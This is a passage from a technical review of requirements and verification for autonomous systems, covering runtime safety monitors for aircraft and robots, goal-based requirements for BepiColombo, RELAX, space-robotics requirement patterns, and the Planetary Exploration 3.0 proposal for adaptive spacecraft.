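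Auto GCAS also has an unusually tractable problem to solve. The ground stays still, so engineers can map it in advance. Whether an aircraft will hit the ground depends on a few quantities that its instruments measure well. The safe action is nearly always to climb, because the sky above a diving fighter is usually empty. When it isn't, climbing can lead to a collision with another aircraft, and the developers had to build a second system to prevent that.

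### Recognising the forbidden state

A monitor can enforce a prohibition only if it can detect when the system is about to violate it. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The original requirement was for the robot to maintain a safe distance from obstacles. To make this checkable, they turned it into a command-reaction requirement that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

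They proved that if the monitor believes an obstacle is too close, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. They used "eventually" because their proof tool could not handle time limits. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is travelling slower than about 0.23 m/s, but the proof would still hold if it travelled faster and hit the wall. Because the proof concerns beliefs, it also assumes that the laser scanner detects the obstacle.

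Tests partly filled this gap. In a simulated waste store, the robot came too close to walls and objects so often under its ordinary navigation software that the team had to adjust the software's settings, and the monitor still had to step in several times. In a laboratory, people moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. These results are good evidence that the monitor is useful, although the test report does not include the number of trials.

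The monitor and the navigation software used the same laser scanner and the same computer. If the scanner missed an obstacle, both programs would miss it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a final version should have separate sensors and processors. The undersea sidecar could have the same weakness, because the thesis calls for a separate team or contract but not separate hardware.

Position is harder to measure under water than in the air. Suppose an undersea vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error that grows by 5 metres for every kilometre it travels. After 80 km the error is 400 metres, so the monitor has to keep the vehicle at least that far from any forbidden area. The vehicle then can't use an 800-metre-wide corridor between two such areas, much as Perseverance had to stop between two craters when its position became too uncertain. With a smaller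 margin, the vehicle could enter a forbidden area while the monitor recorded that it had obeyed the rule.

Other prohibitions require the system to recognise a kind of thing. A rule to keep away from sensitive infrastructure is easy to enforce for a cable on the chart, but for an uncharted cable the vehicle needs sensors that can find it and software that can tell it from an old anchor chain. The block-stacking robot had the same limitation, since it had no feature that represented syrup. The Department of Defense lists defining the safety boundary as a significant challenge for runtime assurance, because the boundary may depend on many quantities and the monitor has to check them all in real time.

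### Choosing a safe action

Once the monitor detects danger, it must respond safely. The inspection robot stops, but Benjumea and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety if it stops next to a hazard. Their monitor also sets every movement command to zero while an obstacle is too close, so a robot that has stopped beside a wall can't back away without a separate recovery procedure. Cars that stop in traffic have shown that a fallback can itself be dangerous.

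The fallback is harder to choose underwater. If the vehicle switches off its motor, a current of 0.5 m/s will carry it 1.8 km in an hour, possibly into the area it was trying to avoid. If it surfaces, it can get its position by satellite and call for help, but it may meet a ship or reveal itself to an enemy. Fasano and Silva leave it to each programme to define its own safe states and conditions for abandoning a mission.

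Prohibitions can also conflict, and a machine cannot always satisfy them by doing nothing. A vehicle under orders not to surface and not to enter an area to the north may meet a northward current stronger than its motor. Whatever it does, it will break one of the rules. The set is unrealisable unless someone adds an assumption about the current's strength or decides in advance which rule takes priority, as the Air Force did by ranking its three requirements.

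Even stopping, the obvious safe action when the robot arm presses too hard on something, could leave the arm pressing on a hand it has pinned against the bench. Going limp could release the hand but might drop a heavy tool on it, and backing away would be best only if nothing were behind the arm. To select the right action, the monitor would need information about what the arm was touching and what was around it, which a force sensor cannot provide.

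## Two proposals for planetary missions: goals with alternatives, and scenarios in place of fixed requirements

An undersea vehicle in trouble can surface and call for help, but a spacecraft arriving at another planet may have to finish a manoeuvre before a radio signal could reach Earth and return. Its designers may also know little about its destination. Autonomy Requirements Engineering, a method from 2013, keeps written requirements for such missions but attaches alternatives to each goal. Planetary Exploration 3.0, a proposal from April 2026, argues that engineers cannot base the whole design of a first mission to an unvisited world on fixed requirements.

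### A goal and its alternatives

Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey, of the Irish software research centre Lero, developed Autonomy Requirements Engineering in a joint project with ESA. Their worked example is BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury. It carries two orbiters, one to study the planet's surface and interior and the other, called Mio, to study its magnetic surroundings. One goal is to place both in orbit. *Autonomy Requirements Engineering* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) applies the method to this goal as follows.

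1. Engineers write down the goal, the reason for it and everything that affects it, including the Sun, Mercury and the ground station.
2. They look for threats to the goal, starting from a template for the class of mission. For a spacecraft like BepiColombo, the threats include solar radiation, extreme temperatures, disturbances to its path and lost radio contact.
3. They write objectives that the spacecraft can pursue when a threat appears. The orbit goal has 15, four of which concern radiation. Both the joined spacecraft and the European orbiter can either shade or switch off their electronics, or use their chemical engines to get away.
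4. They list the capabilities that these objectives need, such as a radiation sensor and a record of how much radiation each instrument can tolerate.
5. They write the result in a formal language, so that a reasoning program on board can use it to choose actions.

A sample policy for Mio shows how the program would choose. A radiation reading above 50 counts as high.

| Radiation reading | Action | Initial probability |
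|---|---|---|
| Above 50 but below 90 | Shade the instruments and switch off electronics | Certain |
| 90 or more | Move the spacecraft up | 50% |
| 90 or more | Move the spacecraft down | 40% |
| 90 or more | Let the program work out an action | 10% |

The program observes the result of each action and revises the probabilities. This could work for a threat that returns often and does little harm each time. But a 40% chance of moving the wrong way is a high risk if the first radiation storm can destroy the electronics.

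A command-reaction list would contain only the table's middle column and its triggers. The method also records the purpose of each action, so the program can try another action if the first fails. An engineer who wants to save weight by removing the radiation sensor can look up which objectives depend on it. The last row of the table differs even more from a command-reaction list, because nobody has specified the action.

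But every row still begins with a radiation reading. The program can generate a response to radiation because somebody listed it as a threat. To find unstated goals, Vassev and Hinchey suggest describing the problems in the system and its surroundings, then negating each description. This is a sensible start, but it produces no goal for a problem that nobody described.

The formal wording can also contain ordinary mistakes. Under the sample specification, Mio achieves its protection goal only when the radiation outside is no longer high. Shading the instruments doesn't change the radiation outside, so Mio could protect them perfectly and still not meet the goal until the storm passed. The published specification is a partial illustration, and its designers would presumably have corrected this before a flight.

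### What happened at Mercury

BepiColombo has since tested the goal but not the method, which Vassev and Hinchey applied to the mission only as a proof of concept. Their case study assumed a launch in 2015 and arrival in 2022. The spacecraft launched in October 2018, according to ESA's *Marking one year until BepiColombo reaches Mercury*. Partial faults in its electric engines then delayed its arrival by almost eleven months, according to Infobae's *Una sonda espacial logró entrar en la órbita de Mercurio* (2026).

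On 21 November 2026, BepiColombo was supposed to fire its thrusters for 37 minutes so that Mercury's gravity could capture it. Techno-Science's *BepiColombo reaches Mercury in an unplanned orbit* (2026) reports that a software failure stopped the thrusters early and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Mercury captured it anyway, in an orbit that takes 75 hours instead of the planned 58. By Kepler's third law, its long axis is (75/58)^(2/3) ≈ 1.19 times the planned length.

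The burn would have failed a test of the command "fire for 37 minutes" but passed a test of the goal "enter orbit around Mercury". This was mainly because BepiColombo's route brought it to Mercury so slowly that it needed only limited braking, which left a margin for a burn that ended early for any reason. Libnanews' *BepiColombo enters orbit around Mercury* (2026) reports that people at ESA adjusted the remaining manoeuvres without adding an engine firing, and still planned to release Mio on 9 or 10 December.

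None of the 15 objectives in the 2013 case study covers a failing engine or software that interrupts a burn. Vassev and Hinchey knew about replanning after a failure, since their template for satellites in low polar Earth orbits includes it, but they did not list it for this goal. However, the case study also requires the spacecraft to adapt to disturbances in its orbit, and a burn that ends early is such a disturbance, whatever caused it. Engineers can cover more cases by describing a threat by its effect than by its cause, as with the late drives of the CADRE lunar rovers.

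### Meeting a requirement as closely as possible

Some requirements in the BepiColombo study, such as being "robust to communication losses", have no clear point at which the spacecraft has met them. Vassev and Hinchey call these soft goals and advise engineers to specify what degree of satisfaction is sufficient. Engineers can express such a degree in RELAX, a requirements language from 2009.

In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues use the example of an office that copies its occupant's business contacts between her phones and computer. The original requirement is that the office shall do this when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards, which it can't do if the network fails. An engineer could add alternatives for different kinds of failure, such as sending the data through a neighbouring device, but the office could still adapt only in ways that somebody had listed.

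With RELAX, engineers instead decide whether each requirement is essential. They mark the essential ones as requirements that must always hold and loosen the others, for example by requiring the office to copy the contacts "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. The software may then use any means it has, including ones the engineers never considered, and may give up a loosened requirement to protect an essential one.

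The language defines "as close as possible" with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. BepiColombo's orbit can serve as an invented example. Being in orbit around Mercury would be essential, while a period of 58 hours would be a target. If T is the actual period in hours and w is the largest difference that still counts for anything, a simple score is

score = 1 − |T − 58| / w, or 0 if this is negative

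The actual orbit of 75 hours scores 0.5 when w = 34 and 0 when w = 17. Testers can use the formula as a test oracle, but the result depends on w, so someone who understands the later manoeuvres has to choose its value.

Engineers using RELAX must also list the relevant properties of the environment, the sensors that provide information about them, and how the two are related. To do this, they must already know which sensors the system has. They can therefore leave open how the system should respond, but they have to specify in advance what it can detect.

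### How alternatives turn back into reactions

Engineers who want to check such requirements automatically have to translate them into logic, and the translation can remove their flexibility. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from 14 publications and wrote them in FRET, the NASA tool also used to check the dressing robot's requirements. They sorted the requirements into patterns, or reusable sentence templates, and classified 70 of the 116 as following some kind of reaction pattern.

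The collection includes ten requirements from Vassev and Hinchey's work on BepiColombo, and in seven of them the spacecraft must now do something "immediately". Under three of these, whenever radiation is above normal, the spacecraft shall immediately turn off its electronics, immediately shield them and immediately get away using its chemical engines. In the original method these were alternatives, chosen according to how strong the radiation was. The translation requires all three at once, even though the spacecraft presumably needs some of its electronics to run the engines. It also omits the original condition that the spacecraft should get away "if possible".

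A more careful translator could keep the alternatives by joining them with "or". But the example illustrates how strongly the available templates favour reactions, even when a requirement began as a goal.

Etumi and colleagues added five patterns of their own, for moving through mission phases, sending data, reconnecting after a lost signal, staying inside a boundary and keeping out of a zone. They showed these to five specialists, including people from the American and Japanese space agencies. Several pointed out that the patterns contained no assumptions about the unpredictable environment, and almost all said that patterns for handling errors and recovering from failures were missing. Under the reconnection pattern, for example, a robot keeps trying until it succeeds, but a real one should probably give up after a while, save power and try again later. Only two of the 116 requirements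 contained a probability, although the specialists said that real requirements are rarely so certain. These omissions partly reflect the contents of the 14 publications, so the agencies' internal documents may not share them.

### Surprises that no requirement mentioned

Planetary Exploration 3.0 came out of a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies in California, and many of its authors work at JPL. Ono and colleagues begin with missions that encountered something their designers had not expected.

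- At the unexpectedly rocky asteroid Bennu, the team of the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft replaced its laser-based navigation with an experimental method that used cameras.
- The InSight lander carried a "mole", a probe that was supposed to dig itself into the ground on Mars and measure heat. It never reached its target depth, probably because the soil did not hold together well enough.
- Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock sample failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder.

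In these cases the engineers knew what they wanted but were wrong about the ground, so the gap was in K. In the Cassini mission to Saturn, the gap was in R, because the scientists had not known what to ask for. Cassini discovered that the moon Enceladus sprays out material that probably comes from an underground ocean, and operators flew the spacecraft through the spray several times. But its instruments could analyse only light molecules, because scientists chose them before anyone had good evidence that Enceladus might support life.

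On Mars, engineers could correct such gaps on the next mission, but Ono and colleagues want one spacecraft to do the work of several. In one of their concepts, the spacecraft would spend about 13 years travelling to Saturn, touring its system and mapping Enceladus, then 1.5 years on the ice and six months in the ocean below. Under the usual method, engineers would have to write the requirements for moving through the ice before launching the orbiter meant to collect data on it.

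They conclude that nobody can fully specify the behaviour of such a spacecraft in advance. Some requirements will depend on what it finds, some will change during the flight and some will be undefined at launch. This is convincing for drilling, driving and sampling, but much less so for the radio or the power supply. The proposal keeps conventional requirements wherever engineers can state them meaningfully.

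### Scenarios and spare abilities

The proposal replaces some fixed requirements with change scenarios. Each states what changes, what condition the spacecraft is in at the time and what it should achieve afterwards. One for the Enceladus mission might read: the vent is half as wide as expected, the lander is on the ice with its melting probe unused, and it shall still obtain a sample of liquid water. Like a command-reaction requirement, this has a trigger, but it specifies a result instead of a reaction, so the spacecraft could melt through the ice, spread a tent over the vent or do something else.

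Engineers would also follow design principles that make adaptation easier. The workshop listed nine, based on earlier missions, published work and its members' judgment. Five of them illustrate the approach.

| Principle | Where it helped | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry extra kinds of sensor | OSIRIS-REx had backup cameras for navigating at Bennu | Mass, power and more data to handle |
| Add movements and switches beyond those needed | InSight used a scoop left over from an earlier design to help its mole | More parts that can fail |
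| Let subsystems connect in new ways | Engineers combined working parts of different thrusters on the asteroid probe Hayabusa | Unintended interactions |
| Carry larger reserves | Hayabusa had enough extra xenon fuel to run the combined thrusters | Waste if nobody needs them |
| Don't block abilities that a part already has | The star tracker on Juno, a Jupiter orbiter, also took pictures for science | Wider margins for heat, power and data |

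Testers can inspect a design to see whether it follows the principles, but they also need evidence that the principles lead to adaptable spacecraft. That evidence is mostly past cases, including failures. The Galileo mission to Jupiter lost its main antenna, and having no way to reverse the mechanism limited the options for recovery. InSight had too few sensors to diagnose its mole's trouble properly, and the scoop did not save the mole. But mission histories rarely mention spare equipment that made no difference, so the cases can't show how often the extra mass is worth carrying.

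The work of testing a spacecraft can grow faster than the work of building it. A spacecraft with 12 components that can each work in two ways has 2^12 = 4,096 possible configurations. With a third way of using each component, it has 3^12 = 531,441. Most will be harmless, but someone has to find the ones that aren't, as with the fault rules on APL's spacecraft. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend adaptability only where the environment is very uncertain, with early checks that the design is feasible.

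### A scale without a definition

The proposed System Adaptivity Level would help customers specify how much adaptability they want. It would be a whole number that engineers could write into a requirement, like NASA's scale for the maturity of technology. So far, the levels have only been illustrated with examples. A subsystem at level 1 might tolerate a stated percentage change in important features of its environment. A system at level 5 might cope with a different kind of objective, and one at level 10 might serve purposes its designers never had in mind.

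Level 1 is testable. If a drill must work in ice up to 30% harder than expected, engineers can prepare such ice and test the drill in it. This requirement covers an unknown value of a known feature. Level 10 has no obvious test, because once testers choose a new purpose, the designers of the next version can prepare for it.

A single adaptivity level also has to combine several qualities, including tolerance of the environment, recovery from faults and the ability to take on new jobs. A spacecraft can be good at one and poor at another. Engineers turned Deep Space 1's science camera into a star tracker after launch, which would suggest a high level, but managers had not let Remote Agent switch the same camera off after each use. Ono and colleagues leave the precise definition of the levels to future work, so nobody can yet put one in a contract and check that the supplier has delivered it.

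### Does adapting to many scenarios predict adapting to new ones?

The proposal moves the emphasis from verification to validation. Engineers would try to establish that a spacecraft can adapt, rather than confirm that it gives the specified output for each input. Ono and colleagues compare this with approving a pilot, who demonstrates acceptable behaviour within certain bounds without facing every possible emergency.

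The comparison depends on the explicit assumption that a system able to adapt to a rich enough set of scenarios will also adapt to related ones that nobody anticipated. Examiners have a century of experience with how well pilot tests predict later flying, and every candidate has ordinary human abilities, such as noticing smoke. A spacecraft, however, may pass a hundred scenarios with methods that work only for those hundred.

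Engineers can test part of the assumption by keeping some scenarios hidden from the designers. If outsiders write 60 scenarios and the spacecraft handles all of them in simulation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than 5% of the scenarios such people would write. That would be useful evidence of general ability, but it covers only surprises that people can imagine and program into a simulator. A hidden scenario run on Schiaparelli's simulator, for example, would have left out the parachute's changing area.

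The word "related" also matters. A lander that has coped with hard, soft and sloping ice in tests will probably cope with soft, sloping ice. It will cope with ice that sticks to its legs only if it can sense the problem and make a movement that frees them. The extra sensors and movements in the design principles are therefore an important part of the proposal, because scenarios alone don't give a spacecraft new ways to notice or respond to problems.

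Ono and colleagues also suggest using AI to generate difficult scenarios, through methods such as adaptive stress testing. They would also use it to sort the results, since large simulation campaigns produce more output than engineers can read. This helps engineers handle the volume of testing but has the same limit as the simulator.

### Testing in flight, and encounters that allow no trial

Engineers traditionally try to test a spacecraft under the conditions in which it will fly. The proposal adds the option to "test while you fly", which leaves some tests until the spacecraft has arrived and checks each ability shortly before the mission needs it. A rover on an unknown moon could drive one metre, measure how far its wheels slipped and then attempt five. Its measurements would reflect features of the real ground that nobody put into a simulator.

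The approach requires time to learn and the ability to recover from mistakes. The rover may learn a great deal by trying a slope that it can reverse down, but it can't learn this way near a cliff, where a mistake could destroy it. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails for short, irreversible events such as flybys.

In their own Neptune mission, the spacecraft would look for plumes erupting from Neptune's moon Triton and fly through one to sample it. It would have to confirm that the plume was real, calculate a new course, check the manoeuvre against its safety rules and fire its engines. Operators could not do this for it, because by the time its pictures were sharp enough for aiming, too little time would remain to send them to Earth and wait for an answer.

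The mission would orbit Neptune and pass Triton repeatedly, which would reduce the problem. The spacecraft could practise finding and tracking plumes from a safe height, and adjust its instruments after each pass. If it detected complex hydrocarbons on one flyby, for example, it could look for particular amino acids on the next. The first low pass through a plume would still be untested, and a probe dropped into Neptune's atmosphere could not try again. For both, engineers would have to rely on simulation and wide margins, like the slow approach that saved BepiColombo's arrival.

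### The evidence so far

Neither proposal has yet been used to control a mission. Besides the BepiColombo study, Vassev and Hinchey reported using their method on the case studies of ASCENS, a European research project. The method can therefore be applied to more than one system, but they reported no comparison with a team using ordinary requirements, so it is unclear whether it finds threats that other engineers would miss.

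The three missions in Planetary Exploration 3.0 are concepts, and one would travel to the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets that nobody has observed directly. The best evidence for the proposal comes from spacecraft that engineers adapted after launch. Perseverance, for instance, now works out its position with a computer that originally served the Ingenuity helicopter. These cases support the value of spare capability and software that people can change, but they are much weaker evidence that a spacecraft could make such changes by itself, since people on Earth analysed the problems and sent the commands.

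Rovers' record of recovering from hazards is more discouraging. In 2005 the Mars rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple, and engineers needed 39 sols to free it. Its twin, Spirit, got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got out, despite months of work. Perseverance plans its own way around rocks, but Ono and colleagues report that recovery from hazards such as sand traps still relies heavily on people. They want future spacecraft to update their own models based on contact with the ground, but describe doing this safely as a major challenge.

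Engineers who work on more ordinary satellites have not settled the basic questions either. In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) propose building some autonomy into every part of a spacecraft, from single components upwards. Their simplest example is a circuit breaker that opens when the current exceeds a threshold, which a command-reaction requirement can describe. The next examples are a motor that points the solar panels and the equipment that generates power. Each has to take account of more of its surroundings than the one before, and the examples stop before the whole satellite or the mission.

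Baker and colleagues end with a list of questions. They first ask what top-level autonomy requirements look like and what they should include. They also ask how engineers should derive requirements for each subsystem from the top-level ones, and how to test abilities that emerge only when many autonomous parts work together. The standard ways to verify a requirement are inspection, demonstration, analysis and test, and they ask whether autonomy needs other methods, such as independent simulations or a comparison with human performance.
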